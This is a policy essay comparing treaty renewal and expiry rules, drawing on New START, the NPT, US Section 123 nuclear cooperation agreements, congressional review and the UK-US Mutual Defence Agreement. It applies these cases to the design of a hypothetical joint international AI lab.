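Both treaties therefore lapsed, although START I allowed unlimited extensions and New START allowed only one. The governments were more interested in a successor in 2009, when they were close to agreeing on one, than in 2026, when they had not started negotiating. An unlimited option to extend is still worth having. Including it does no harm, and it may be the only quick solution when a new agreement is late, but both parties have to want to use it.

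### The case for forcing a decision

The Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), which aims to stop the spread of nuclear weapons, required a decision in another way. The United States and the Soviet Union, its main drafters, first wanted it to last indefinitely, while other governments wanted a renewable term. As a compromise, Article X.2 required a single conference, 25 years after the treaty entered into force in 1970, to decide by a majority of the parties whether it would continue indefinitely or for "an additional fixed period or periods". Graham pointed out in *The Duration of the Nuclear NonProliferation Treaty* (1989) that the majority's choice would bind every party without an amendment. The conference could not choose to let the treaty expire, although governments disputed what would follow if it failed to decide. In 1995 the conference extended the treaty indefinitely.

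Barbara Koremenos gives the best-developed explanation of why states would want to reopen an agreement that works. States sign agreements without knowing how the benefits will turn out, and a state that fears a bad result may refuse to sign a permanent one. A fixed term protects it, much as a right to withdraw does, because the state can join, see how the agreement works in practice and renegotiate when the term ends.

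The International Coffee Agreement of 1962 gave each exporting country a quota, which also determined its voting power. Brazil and Colombia wanted to preserve their dominant shares, while African producers, whose output was growing fast, wanted shares that could change. A permanent division would have been very hard to agree on, but the agreement had a limited term, so both groups could accept the first quotas knowing they would bargain again over the next.

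Koremenos (2005) tested the idea in *Contracting around International Uncertainty*, using a random sample of agreements in economics, the environment, human rights and security. States used fixed terms more often when uncertainty was greater and when they were more averse to risk, and less often when a fixed term was more burdensome. Koremenos reports in *The Continent of International Law* that the typical agreement has a limited duration, as do just over half of environmental agreements and more than 80 percent of economic ones. This is surprising if, as many scholars of international relations believe, states make their promises credible by limiting their own future choices.

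The New START talks support part of the argument. The Trump administration did not seriously pursue arms control with Russia for more than three years, Reif and Bugos write, and then negotiated for six months as the deadline approached. Those negotiations led Russia to offer a one-year freeze on all warheads, although it had long resisted limits on its shorter-range weapons. After Biden extended the treaty without conditions, Ryabkov said that the freeze had been part of a package and that there was no reason to return to it. Russia would have had less reason to make the offer if the treaty had renewed automatically.

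Still, the offer never became an agreement, and Koremenos's data show when states choose a fixed term, but not how well they renegotiate at the end of it. A fixed term also doesn't have to end in reauthorization. Some investment treaties continue automatically after the first term, and their parties can still learn from experience and ask for changes. Her findings are good evidence that states value limited commitments, but the case for making expiry the default also depends on whether parties renegotiate more successfully when the agreement will otherwise end.

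The coffee exporters negotiated a new agreement when the old one ended because they all still wanted to manage the market together. The United States and Russia had also learned a great deal by 2026, but this had moved their positions further apart. The United States had seen China's arsenal grow and no longer wanted limits that applied only to itself and Russia. Russia had come to see arms control as inseparable from the rest of its relations with the United States, including the war in Ukraine.

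Time is another difficulty. Before New START expired in 2026, the Congressional Research Service judged that a treaty covering new Russian systems and shorter-range weapons could take years to complete. A deadline can prompt governments to start negotiating, but if they start six months before it, they only have time to finish a simple agreement. The parties to START I began with a shared aim and still didn't complete its successor before it expired.

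### Would permanent treaties have survived?

Expiry dates do not seem to be the main problem, because states have also withdrawn from treaties of unlimited duration. The United States left the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 2002. In 2019, citing Russian violations, it left the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987, which banned a class of American and Soviet land-based missiles. Russia left the Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe in 2023.

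RUSI, a British defence research institute, argues that all arms control agreements rest on political and military conditions outside the text. In its view, New START depended on a brief period of better relations and on the assumption that only two nuclear powers mattered, and was likely to fail once those conditions disappeared. The INF Treaty fits this account well, since it had unlimited duration but still ended once one party believed the other was cheating.

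Making a treaty permanent can still help it last, because withdrawal takes a deliberate act that governments sometimes avoid. Neither party withdrew from New START in its fifteen years, although Trump disliked the treaty during both of his terms and Russia was openly hostile to the United States after 2022. When Putin wanted to punish Washington in 2023, he suspended the treaty rather than leaving it. Without an expiry date, New START might well have remained in force after February 2026.

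One weakness of this evidence is that the expiry date itself may have discouraged withdrawal. A government that dislikes a treaty has little reason to accept the diplomatic damage of leaving when the treaty will end in a year or two anyway. If New START had been permanent, Trump might have withdrawn from it, as he did from the INF Treaty.

A permanent New START would probably have stayed as it was after 2023, when the United States and Russia roughly kept to the limits but had stopped inspections and data exchanges. A country can respect a warhead limit by not deploying more warheads, but inspections and data exchanges require it to keep admitting foreign inspectors and supplying information. Russia could end that cooperation while the treaty was still in force. A joint AI lab would need its members to keep supplying money, staff and computing power, so it would depend on the kind of cooperation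 that stopped first under New START.

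## US nuclear cooperation agreements under both rules

The United States has 26 civilian nuclear cooperation agreements in force. Some renew automatically, while others lapse unless the governments act in time, as New START did. The United States negotiated all of them under the same law, so they allow a closer comparison of the two rules than treaties on unrelated subjects do.

Section 123 of the Atomic Energy Act of 1954 requires the United States to have an agreement with a partner before significant civilian nuclear exports. Officials call such an agreement a 123 agreement.

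### What a 123 agreement permits

*Nuclear Cooperation with Other Countries* (Kerr and Nikitin 2026), a guide for the US Congress, explains that a 123 agreement authorizes cooperation but does not guarantee that any will take place. American companies can export reactors, critical reactor parts or reactor fuel only under such an agreement, and they still need a licence for each export.

In return, the partner promises not to use the exports for weapons or any other military purpose. It must also get American consent before enriching or reprocessing the material. Enrichment raises the share of uranium that can sustain a chain reaction, and reprocessing separates plutonium from used fuel. Both have civilian uses but can also produce material for bombs.

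A company can share reactor designs or train a foreign plant's staff without a 123 agreement if the Secretary of Energy authorizes it. When an agreement lapses, exports of reactors and fuel stop, but exchanges of information may continue. Safeguards remain in place on material that the partner has already received.

A new agreement must go before Congress and can take effect after 90 days of "continuous session" unless Congress enacts a resolution against it. The count includes weekends but leaves out formal recesses of more than three days, and it restarts if Congress adjourns at the end of its two-year term. Congress has never disapproved a 123 agreement, according to the law firm Morgan Lewis' *United States and Thailand Sign 123 Agreement for Peaceful Nuclear Cooperation* (2025), so none of the gaps described below came from a vote to reject a new text.

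### Eleven agreements continue by default

Section 123 requires each agreement to state its duration, but negotiators choose the renewal rule. The table sorts the 26 agreements by the terms that Kerr and Nikitin list.

| What happens at the end of the term | Number | Partners |
|---|---|---|
| The agreement renews for five years at a time, or ten for India | 9 | Australia, Canada, Euratom, India, Morocco, South Korea, Switzerland, Turkey, Vietnam |
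| It continues until a party ends it | 1 | Japan |
| It has no end date | 1 | Taiwan |
| The parties can agree to extend it | 2 | Argentina, Brazil |
| The parties must start talks on an extension at least two years earlier | 2 | Philippines, Singapore |
| It specifies nothing, so continuing requires a new agreement and a review by Congress | 11 | China, Indonesia, International Atomic Energy Agency, Kazakhstan, Mexico, Norway, Russia, Thailand, Ukraine, United Arab Emirates, United Kingdom |

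If nobody acts, eleven agreements continue and fifteen end. The agreements with the Philippines and Singapore are among the fifteen, because a duty to start talks does not extend an agreement if the talks fail. The agreements with Argentina and Brazil at least allow the parties to extend the existing text, as New START did.

The United States seems to have moved away from automatic renewal. South Korea's agreement, signed in June 2015, is the most recent in the table to include it. None of the six agreements in the table signed since then renews automatically. Congress was still reviewing a further agreement, with Saudi Arabia, in September 2026, according to nuclear-news' *U.S.-Saudi Nuclear Deal Clears Vienna Hurdle As Congress Review Continues* (2026).

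### Renewals that needed no decision

Four agreements have continued past their first terms without a new decision. Japan's first term ended in July 2018. Turkey's fifteen-year term ended in June 2023, and the agreement renewed for five years. Morocco's agreement has also continued, although Kerr and Nikitin give inconsistent dates for it, listing a thirty-year term from May 1981 but an expiry date in May 2021.

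The largest renewal, in April 2026, was of the United States' agreement with Euratom, the European Atomic Energy Community. Euratom made the agreement on behalf of the European Union's members, now 27, and it entered into force on April 12, 1996. CORDIS's *Agreement for cooperation in the peaceful uses of nuclear energy*, a summary from the EU's research information service, describes a first term of thirty years followed by periods of five. Either party can end the agreement when a period runs out by giving six months' written notice.

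The United States or Euratom would have had to give notice by October 12, 2025, to stop the first renewal. Kerr and Nikitin still counted the agreement as active in September 2026, so it evidently renewed. Either party can next leave on ordinary notice in April 2031.

A lapse of the Euratom agreement would have affected other countries too. In May 2025 the US Department of Energy proposed to let Australia send nuclear material under US controls to France for reprocessing. The proposal relied on both the Australian and the Euratom agreements (Federal Register, 2025). If the Euratom agreement had expired, Australia might have lost this route for later shipments, even though its own agreement runs until 2040.

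Renewal also left old permissions in place. Japan's 1988 agreement came with thirty years of advance consent to send used fuel to Europe for reprocessing. The Arms Control Association's *The U.S. Atomic Energy Act Section 123 At a Glance*, last reviewed in 2023, still lists Japan and Euratom among the partners with broad American approval for enrichment and reprocessing. If either agreement had needed a new text, opponents of reprocessing could have used the occasion to demand stricter terms.

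The 1985 US agreement with China came up for renewal in 2015, and its language on consent to reprocessing was unclear. China suggested a simple renewal, but Richard Stratford, who directed the State Department's nuclear energy office, feared that Congress would ask awkward questions about an old text sent back with "a one-paragraph renewal", as Schneider and Fletcher (2014) reported in *Administration in Negotiations on Several 123 Agreements in 2014*. He gave China a model agreement to study instead. The two governments signed a new agreement in April 2015, and it took effect that October.

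The need for a decision therefore helped bring about a new agreement with China, while Japan and the United States could leave theirs unchanged. Whether leaving an agreement unchanged is a fault depends on one's view of the old terms, since a country that values its reprocessing rights has good reason to prefer automatic renewal.

Parties can still amend an agreement that renews automatically. Canada and the United States agreed in 1999 to extend their nuclear cooperation agreement to January 2030 and then for five years at a time. According to *A List of Bilateral Civilian Interstate Nuclear Cooperation Agreements*, they amended it again in 2023, with more than six years of the term left.

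Critics object instead that five years is too short for the nuclear industry. In *Nuclear Exports to European Allies*, which the Heritage Foundation published three days before the Euratom notice deadline, Embree and Spencer (2025) argued that a cycle of short extensions would hurt business stability. They wanted the US government to update its agreements with European allies and extend each for at least ten years.

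Russia is building Turkey's first nuclear power plant under a contract that gives it control for the plant's whole life, which Embree and Spencer put at up to 80 years from construction to decommissioning. An American supplier in Turkey has a legal framework that either government can end in 2028. Automatic renewal makes the framework likely to continue, but a company planning for decades may want a guarantee.

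The Euratom agreement also stayed in force for the remaining members after the United Kingdom, which had relied on it, left the European Union and Euratom. The United Kingdom and the United States signed a separate agreement in May 2018 and brought it into force on December 31, 2020, as the transition out of the EU ended. A country that wanted to leave a joint AI lab but keep using its models could likewise sign a separate agreement before leaving, if the lab and its remaining members agreed.

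### Where agreements lapsed

Several partners whose agreements did not renew automatically have had gaps or are still without an agreement.

| Partner | Old agreement ended | New agreement in force | What the gap affected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thailand | 2014 | July 9, 2025 | Exports of reactors and fuel, although Thailand had shelved its reactor plans |
| Norway | By June 2016 | January 19, 2017 | Transfers of nuclear material, including fuel for research |
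| Egypt | December 2021 | None by September 2026 | Any export of American reactors or fuel |
| South Africa | December 4, 2022 | None by September 2026 | Fuel components for the Koeberg power station |

South Africa lost the most, because it had an operating power station that used American fuel. Its agreement took effect on December 4, 1997 and ran for 25 years. In the South African Government's *Mineral Resources and Energy on expiry of South Africa and USA Nuclear Cooperation Agreement*, the energy department said it had opened talks on a replacement in 2018, about four years before the agreement expired.

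President Biden sent Congress a proposed text on September 2, 2022. Even without a congressional recess, the 90-day review would have lasted until December 1, three days before the old agreement expired. The new agreement did not take effect in time. After the lapse, the South African department said that negotiations were continuing and that the two sides had resolved to speed them up.

In December 2022, within weeks of the agreement's expiry, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission suspended an export licence held by Westinghouse, an American reactor company, Daily Maverick (2023) reported. The licence allowed Westinghouse to send components to its subsidiary in Sweden, which would assemble them into fuel for Koeberg. The Commission had granted it partly because South Africa had given assurances that the 123 agreement would cover the components, which it could no longer do after it expired.

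Koeberg already had the fuel for its current cycle and did not expect its next Westinghouse delivery until early 2024, according to The Citizen. This gave the two governments about a year to find a solution. South Africa was already suffering from power cuts, but its government said there was "no immediate crisis", according to World Nuclear News' *'No crisis' for Koeberg fuel supply as South Africa continues loadshedding*.

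A joint AI lab would have less time than a power station, because it cannot store computing power the way a station can keep a stock of fuel. If a member supplied computing power under an agreement that lapsed, the lab could lose access the same day.

Thailand went eleven years without an agreement, which seems to have done very little harm. The country had planned up to five reactors, the first to start operating in 2020, but postponed them indefinitely after the 2011 Fukushima accident, so it had little reason to hurry over an agreement that allowed reactor imports. Interest returned when heat waves raised demand for electricity and Thailand began to consider two small reactors that would start operating by 2037. The two governments then signed a new agreement, well before any reactor would need to be shipped.

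The gap in Norway's agreement affected research. Under the old agreement, for example, Euratom was to send Norway five used fuel rods for examination, according to the U.S. Department of Energy's *Proposed Subsequent Arrangement*. The rods contained about seven kilograms of American uranium and 85 grams of plutonium. Without an agreement, Norway could not count on more such transfers.

The congressional calendar nearly made this gap longer. President Obama sent the new agreement to Congress on June 14, 2016, three days after it was signed. Members worried that Congress would adjourn before the review period ended, which would have restarted the count in 2017, so Congress approved the agreement through a separate law on December 16. It had prepared a similar bill for Australia in 2010, but that review period ended in time.

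The Arms Control Association noted that Egypt's agreement was due to expire in December 2021 and had no renewal terms. It no longer appears among the active agreements. The United States cannot export reactors or fuel to Egypt without a new agreement, but it is hard to tell whether either government has wanted such exports.

### South Korea's extra two years

South Korea came close to a similar lapse. Its agreement, signed in 1972, was due to expire in March 2014, and talks on a replacement had stalled over enrichment and reprocessing. Seoul wanted advance consent to use both technologies. Stratford explained that South Korea wanted to develop them because it was becoming a major exporter of nuclear technology.

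The United States pointed to a 1992 joint declaration in which North and South Korea had restricted enrichment and reprocessing. South Korea answered that the North had repeatedly violated it. The United States argued that the South would not bring the North closer to compliance by enriching or reprocessing too.

The Obama administration asked Congress to extend the old agreement with South Korea for two years without changing its terms. After the House of Representatives approved the extension, the Senate Foreign Relations Committee did the same in January 2014, but also required the administration to report on the talks every 180 days. Bob Corker, the committee's senior Republican, said that negotiators "remain at loggerheads" and that he could not support what South Korea was asking for. He and others could still accept a short extension because it kept trade going without deciding the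 dispute. The two governments agreed to meet every quarter.

The United States and South Korea signed a new agreement in June 2015 and brought it into force on November 25, about four months before the extension would have expired. South Korea still did not obtain advance consent to enrich uranium or reprocess spent fuel, as Kim (2026) notes in *The U.S.-Saudi Nuclear Deal Is a Test Case for South Korean Uranium Enrichment*.

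The new agreement did change the renewal rule. It runs for twenty years and then renews for five years at a time, so the two governments should not need another emergency extension in 2035. Kerr and Nikitin give November 2035 as the end of the first term. The U.S. Department of Energy's *123 Agreements for Peaceful Cooperation* gives November 2040, when the first renewal would end.

The deadline kept both governments negotiating, and they completed a text, but it did not settle the question that had delayed them. The agreement that the United States signed with Saudi Arabia in July 2026 has since reopened that question, because it would create a path to enrichment on Saudi soil, depending on a two-year joint study. Kim writes that South Koreans, whose own agreement has nine years to run, have followed the Saudi agreement closely for this reason.

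The 2014 extension might be the most useful precedent for a joint AI lab. The parties disagreed about future terms but agreed to continue on the old ones for a limited time. They had to go through Congress because the old agreement did not include an option to extend. Founders could avoid the risk of having to go through a legislature by writing a short extension option into the lab's agreement from the start.

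### How much the rule explains

Every agreement known to have come up for automatic renewal continued, while four that needed a replacement lapsed. This evidence is limited because it rests on four lapses and not many more automatic renewals. Needing a new text also did not always cause trouble. Besides China's, new texts for Taiwan and the International Atomic Energy Agency went through in 2014, and Schneider and Fletcher described both as less controversial than South Korea's.

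The United States also chose which renewal rule to offer each partner, and may have offered automatic renewal to those it expected to keep. Japan and Euratom, for example, have large nuclear industries and close relations with Washington, and would probably have renewed their agreements under any rule. The pattern has exceptions, since Morocco and Vietnam have automatic renewal and the United Kingdom does not.

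Lapses can also reflect a lack of interest, as in Thailand. If neither side wants to trade, letting an agreement expire does no harm, so automatic renewal may bring no benefit. The encyclopedia entry *Section 123 Agreement* also lists Bangladesh and Colombia as former partners, but we cannot attribute the loss of those agreements to the renewal rule without knowing whether the two countries still wanted American reactors.

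The agreements with South Africa and South Korea are better evidence, because in both cases the governments wanted to continue and were already negotiating. South Africa's agreement lapsed four years after talks began, and South Korea's survived only because Congress acted. Automatic renewal would have kept both agreements in force during the talks unless a party gave notice. The rule probably matters most when the parties want to continue but cannot finish a new text in time.

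The four renewals are good evidence that automatic renewal prevents accidental lapses. They are weaker evidence that it would keep a divided group together, because none took place during a serious quarrel over the agreement's terms. They also didn't test the opposite danger, that a party stays in an agreement it has come to regret because it missed the notice window.

A new agreement closes a gap only when it enters into force, which can be months or years after signature. Singapore's took a little over four months, Thailand's almost six and the Philippines' seven and a half, while Mexico's took four and a half years and Turkey's nearly eight. A rule requiring talks two years before expiry, as in the Singapore and Philippines agreements, is better than no rule, but South Africa had four years and still missed its expiry date.

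### The next deadlines

Seven agreements will reach the end of a term between October 2027 and January 2030, which will allow a better comparison of the two rules. If nobody acts, three will renew and four will end.

| Date | Partner | Default outcome |
|---|---|---|
| October 16, 2027 | Argentina | Ends |
| June 2, 2028 | Turkey | Renews for five years |
| June 23, 2028 | Switzerland | Renews for five years |
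| May 28, 2029 | Ukraine | Ends |
| September 15, 2029 | Brazil | Ends |
| November 5, 2029 | Kazakhstan | Ends |
| January 1, 2030 | Canada | Renews for five years |

Argentina's agreement expires first. Argentina and Brazil can extend their existing agreements if the United States consents. Ukraine and Kazakhstan will need new ones, which must go through Congress. Indonesia's agreement expires after these, in December 2031, and also has no renewal terms.

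The American government intends to act before these dates. In May 2025 President Trump ordered the State Department to "aggressively renegotiate" agreements due to expire within ten years (Federal Register, 2025). The executive order also called for at least twenty new agreements by the end of the 120th Congress, in January 2029. A December 2025 law, now in the U.S. Code's *International nuclear energy* section, directs the Secretary of State to pursue renewal or renegotiation where it is in the American interest, and to seek the highest standards of safety, security and nonproliferation. According to a summary by PolicyRisk, the department's first report to Congress is due within a year of the law, by December 18, 2026.

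These instructions could prevent some lapses, but they also make the coming deadlines harder to interpret. If the United States concludes a new agreement with Ukraine in 2028, the old renewal rule will never apply. The higher standards may also slow the talks, because a partner willing to keep its present terms for another thirty years may resist stricter ones. If renegotiation failed, the existing agreements with Switzerland and Canada would stay in force, while those with Ukraine and Kazakhstan would expire.

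## What each rule does to parliamentary control

Congress will not have to vote on the US agreements with Turkey, Switzerland and Canada if they renew on schedule between 2028 and 2030. An agreement can continue without the governments sending each other anything or asking their parliaments for approval. Each state's law determines when its government needs that approval, so an agreement that renews automatically between governments can still require a parliamentary vote. The successor to an expired agreement can also take effect without a vote.

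| Between the governments | Inside the state | If parliament does nothing | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agreement renews automatically | No vote is needed | It continues | US agreement with Vietnam |
| The agreement renews automatically | A vote is needed to keep carrying it out | It continues on paper, but the state stops carrying it out | A US Senate bill of 2014 |
| The agreement ends and a new one replaces it | The new text takes effect unless parliament objects | The new agreement takes effect | US agreement with Taiwan, 2014 |
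| The agreement ends unless the governments extend it | Parliament must approve the extension | It ends | New START in Russia, 2021 |

### How Congress consents by silence

Inaction by Congress during the 90-day review of a standard 123 agreement counts as consent. Both chambers' foreign affairs committees have the text for the first 30 days. The committees can waive all or part of that period, according to the text of the law in the U.S. House of Representatives' *Constitution, Jefferson's Manual, and the Rules of the House of Representatives*.

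To stop the agreement, both chambers must pass a joint resolution of disapproval. The president can veto it, and probably would if the president's own officials had just negotiated the agreement. Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of each chamber, so if all 100 senators vote, 34 of them can save an agreement that the other 66 want to stop. If the law required a resolution of approval instead, a majority in either chamber could block the agreement.

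Congress must approve an agreement that fails any of the nine nonproliferation requirements in section 123. Only the agreement with India has needed such special legislation. The others met the requirements and could take effect without a vote.

Rolling terms allow an agreement to continue past its initial term without a vote. The US agreement with Vietnam runs for thirty years and "shall continue in force thereafter" for five years at a time, unless either party ends it at the end of a period. Congress had 90 days in 2014 to object to this agreement, which could remain in force for the rest of the century.

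### The 2014 hearing

In January 2014 President Obama sent Congress a new agreement with Taiwan that had no end date. Later that month senators questioned officials and outside experts about 123 agreements in general, at a hearing recorded in the Senate Foreign Relations Committee's *Section 123* (2015).

Most of the questions concerned enrichment and reprocessing. Several senators wanted more partners to make a binding promise to do neither, as the United Arab Emirates had in 2009. They called this the "gold standard". The length of an agreement affects such demands, because Congress has the most influence over the terms when a text comes before it.

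Senator Corker acknowledged that Taiwan had made the promise. He objected that unlimited duration would bypass congressional review after the initial period, and cautioned that it "should not become common practice". He also proposed requiring Congress to approve every agreement that fell short of the gold standard.

Sharon Squassoni's *Civilian Nuclear Cooperation Agreements* (2014), written testimony from a nonproliferation expert at the Center for Strategic and International Studies, described Taiwan's agreement as part of a longer trend. Before Congress tightened the law in 1978, agreements usually had a fixed term and no provision for extension. Taiwan's old agreement ran for 42 years and South Korea's for 41. Later agreements allowed extensions by mutual consent, renewed automatically or had no end date. Squassoni wrote that the automatic and indefinite versions "seem designed to circumvent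 the congressional approval process in the long run".

She was describing how things appeared, and elsewhere in the same testimony she wrote that it was unclear whether American officials wanted to avoid Congress or were meeting their partners' demands.

Thomas Countryman, the assistant secretary of state responsible for nonproliferation, explained that Taiwan's 123 agreement has an unlimited term because international inspections there depend on it. The inspectors work under a separate agreement among Taiwan, the United States and the International Atomic Energy Agency, which lasts only as long as the 123 agreement does. If the 123 agreement ended, the inspectors could keep checking existing material but could not cover anything new, and all nuclear trade that required safeguards would stop. American companies had supplied every power reactor on the island, and the United States supplied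 all the fuel. Either side could still end the new agreement on a year's notice.

Senator Tim Kaine asked whether 123 agreements in general were fixed-term or open-ended. "We have both," Countryman answered, adding that the United States and its partners were now seeking "longer term or open-ended" ones. He said this did not end Congress's role, but he did not explain what that role would be. He later told Senator John McCain that the State Department did not assume its partners would never change, and that it kept controls and inspections for that reason.

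When Corker asked whether agreements might last ten years instead of thirty, Daniel Poneman, the deputy secretary of energy, replied that longer agreements usually served American purposes better because they imposed the strictest nonproliferation controls in the world. He made an exception for partners that gave up more than the law required. A government might be more willing to promise not to enrich uranium if it could revisit the promise after ten years.

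The senators did not raise duration again in their written questions after the hearing, so these answers are the administration's main defense of its policy in the hearing record. Countryman's argument is a good reason to avoid an expiry date for Taiwan, since a lapse could have shut down the island's nuclear trade. But it applies to few other partners, because most partners' inspections do not depend on a 123 agreement.

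Poneman's argument is more general but weaker, because safeguards on material already supplied continue after an agreement ends. A lapse mainly prevents the United States from putting future supplies under its controls. That is still a loss if the partner buys from another country with looser rules.

Two witnesses disagreed about approval votes. Marvin Fertel, head of the nuclear industry's trade association, said he worried less about Congress rejecting agreements than about how long votes would take. American companies compete with suppliers backed by their governments, and a customer unsure when an agreement will take effect can buy elsewhere. Henry Sokolski, director of a nonproliferation research center, answered that Congress could set a deadline for its vote. A deadline would limit the delay, but the customer would still risk a rejection.

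### A vote after thirty years

In May 2014 Robert Menendez, the committee's Democratic chairman, introduced a resolution to approve the Vietnam agreement and limit most later agreements to thirty years. The limit went against the State Department's interest in agreements with no expiration date, as Jacobson noted in *Sen. Menendez Introduces Bill Approving Vietnam ‘123’ Deal* (2014). The U.S. Senate's *S. J. Res. 36* (2014) contains both Menendez's original text and the version the committee replaced it with in July.

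| | Menendez's text | The committee's text |
|---|---|---|
| What stops thirty years after entry into force | New export licences | Spending to implement any aspect of the agreement |
| What allows it to continue | A joint resolution enacted in the last five years | A presidential certification in the last five years, and a joint resolution |
| Longest further period | 30 years | 30 years |
| Exempt partners | NATO members, Australia, Israel, Japan, South Korea, New Zealand, Taiwan, the International Atomic Energy Agency | Taiwan, the International Atomic Energy Agency |
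| Exempt agreements | Any in force by August 1, 2014 | Any in force by August 1, 2014 |

The committee's text would have required the president to certify that the partner had kept to the agreement and that continuing it still served the American interest. Both versions also exempted amendments to agreements that were themselves exempt. The committee's text dropped the exemption for most allies, which would have brought South Korea's new 2015 agreement under the limit.

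Neither version would have changed the agreement between the United States and Vietnam, which would still have renewed every five years after the first thirty. But American law would have required a vote before the United States could keep carrying it out.

Without new licences, exports would have stopped, but American officials could have kept enforcing the controls on material already in Vietnam. A ban on spending for "any aspect" of the agreement, read literally, would have stopped that enforcement too. A parliament that wants the power to end cooperation may still want some obligations to continue, and it has to draft the law so that they can.

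The committee approved its text by voice vote on July 22, with Senator Edward Markey recorded against it. According to the Senate Foreign Relations Committee's *S.J. Res. 36, a Joint Resolution Relating to the Approval and Implementation* (2014), members first rejected two stricter amendments. Corker's, which failed by voice vote, would have added to the nine requirements a promise to forgo enrichment and reprocessing, and agreements without that promise would have needed a vote of approval. Markey's, which failed eleven to five, would have cut off funds for cooperation with countries that took certain steps toward enrichment or reprocessing.

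The full Senate passed the resolution on July 31, also by voice vote (Congressional Record, *Daily Digest*, 2014). The Senate therefore did not record how each senator voted on a rule that would force later Congresses to decide.

On August 1, the House sent the resolution to its Foreign Affairs Committee, where it died, according to LegiScan's *US SJR36* (2014). LegiScan's summary describes a ban on export licences, as in Menendez's first draft, instead of the Senate committee's ban on spending.

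The House had little time because only two of the 90 days for reviewing the Vietnam agreement remained when Congress left for its August recess, as the Arms Control Association's *Vietnam Pact Nears End of Hill Review* reported. The nuclear industry's representative, Daniel Lipman, had told a House committee in July that the industry had "no quarrel" with a thirty-year limit, as long as talks on renewal began early enough.

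The review ended in early September, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S.-Vietnam Nuclear Cooperation Agreement*, and the two governments then needed only to exchange diplomatic notes. Even if the resolution had become law, Congress would not have had to vote on the agreement again until the 2040s, when few of the senators who approved the limit were likely to still be in office.

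### Britain removes an expiry date

Ten years later the British and American governments ended the need for a much more frequent renewal. Their 1958 Mutual Defence Agreement is the basis for cooperation on Britain's nuclear weapons and submarines. Most of it had no end date, but Article III bis, which covers transfers of material and equipment, expired unless the governments renewed it. They had recently done so every ten years, and the next expiry was at the end of 2024. An amendment that year made the article permanent.

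The Ministry of Defence said in its *Explanatory Memorandum on the Amendment to the Agreement* that the government wanted to make the whole agreement "enduring" and secure continued cooperation with the United States. It added that the agreement had allowed Britain to cut the cost of its nuclear deterrent significantly while keeping it operationally independent.

The ministry mentioned no difficulty with earlier renewals. Permanence therefore mainly protects Britain against a future American government that might delay a renewal or ask for something in return. That is a serious concern because Britain relies on American cooperation to maintain its deterrent, and submarines and warheads stay in service for decades.

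The governments made other changes in the same amendment. Britain no longer has to indemnify the United States for damage caused by submarine propulsion equipment after it leaves American territory. Instead, each side waives certain claims against the other. Provisions on naval propulsion now apply in both directions. An expiry date is a convenient time to update old terms, and without one, future governments will have to find another occasion to do so.

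Parliament's role resembled that of Congress. Under the Constitutional Reform and Governance Act 2010, before ratifying a treaty, the British government lays it before Parliament for 21 sitting days. The government can then ratify the treaty unless either House has voted against ratification, and only the House of Commons can keep blocking it. The Act does not require a debate or a vote, and Parliament cannot remove one clause while accepting the rest. A member of Parliament who liked the new liability terms but wanted to keep the expiry date could not vote for that combination.

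The amendment received some scrutiny from the House of Lords International Agreements Committee, which began examining it on September 30, 2024, and published a report on October 17, according to the UK Parliament's *Amendment to UK-US Mutual Defence Agreement* (2024). A committee can still choose to study the agreement, but the end of a ten-year period will no longer give it a reason to do so.

The ministry promised to follow the 2010 Act for any later amendment that requires ratification. But the agreement has no procedure for amendments, and the ministry explained that the two governments would decide each time how to give their consent. If they chose a form that did not need ratification, the promise would not apply. It also would not apply if they left the agreement unchanged, because the transfers would continue without an amendment.

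### Does renewal lead to real scrutiny?

A date on which an agreement must return to parliament is valuable only if members use it, and the American record gives some reason to doubt that they will. Countryman confirmed that by January 2014 neither chamber of Congress had voted to disapprove any of the 23 agreements then in force. Sokolski told senators that some agreements had gone through without even a hearing. Legally required votes can also be perfunctory, as in 2021, when both chambers of Russia's parliament approved the New START extension in a day.

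Long terms weaken parliamentary control further. Taiwan reportedly began a secret nuclear weapons program in the 1960s and continued it into the 1980s. Its 1972 agreement with the United States ran through the later part of that period without coming up for renewal. American diplomats pressed Taiwan to stop in the mid-1970s, without waiting for the agreement to expire. Squassoni told the Senate Foreign Relations Committee that Congress received its first formal assessment of the proliferation risk there only in 2014, because the 1978 law requiring such assessments applied to new agreements.

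Still, a parliament can influence an agreement without voting it down. The Senate committee attached a reporting duty to South Korea's extension, and awkward questions led Stratford to seek a new text with China. Countryman told Corker that "Congress is present even when you do not know that you are", because American negotiators stress Congress's interest in nonproliferation from the start of each negotiation. He had reason to flatter the senators, but Stratford's decision supports his claim.

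Automatic renewal removes this influence, sometimes where it is most needed. Sokolski pointed out that the State Department was insisting on a new agreement with South Korea while planning to let Japan's continue in 2018. Japan had built a large reprocessing plant at Rokkasho that, if it opened, could produce enough plutonium for about 2,000 bombs a year, while South Korea had no such plant. Sokolski wanted Congress to demand new talks with Japan, even if they changed nothing, because Japan would have to explain its plans.

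The two agreements came due at different times and under different rules, and those rules determined which ally Congress would examine. Congress could have held hearings on Japan at any time, but no deadline forced it to. An expiry date seems to prompt scrutiny more reliably than members' own initiative, although the scrutiny may fall on the less important case.

Britain's ten-year cycle was better in one respect, since it gave Parliament three opportunities for scrutiny in the time that Menendez's limit would have given Congress one. But each depended on members choosing to act within a short period, and doing nothing counted as consent. When the governments made Article III bis permanent, they ended these opportunities, though Parliament had never been guaranteed a vote.

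### Budgets, reports and termination rights

Parliaments that no longer vote on renewal keep other powers, often the most useful being control of money. That control gives them little influence over a 123 agreement, which mainly permits trade between companies and costs the government almost nothing. The British ministry likewise expected no direct cost from the 2024 amendment apart from the cost of ratifying it.

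A joint AI lab would need large sums every year for computers and staff. In most democracies the parliament would have to approve that money, so it could question ministers about the lab every year even if the founding agreement renewed automatically. But it might hesitate to refuse or cut the money, because refusing to pay could leave the country in breach of its obligations while the lab carried on with less, and a cut would not by itself change how the lab was run.

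Regular reports carry no risk of an accidental lapse. Squassoni suggested that Congress require a fresh proliferation assessment at intervals, even for agreements with no end date. She also complained that some past assessments did little more than recite how an agreement met the legal requirements. The committee's version of S.J. Res. 36 would have required more, including a history of the partner's suspect activities, a comparison with other agreements in the region and an explanation of the agreement's duration. But reports put less pressure on members than an expiry date does, because members can ignore even a good report without consequences.

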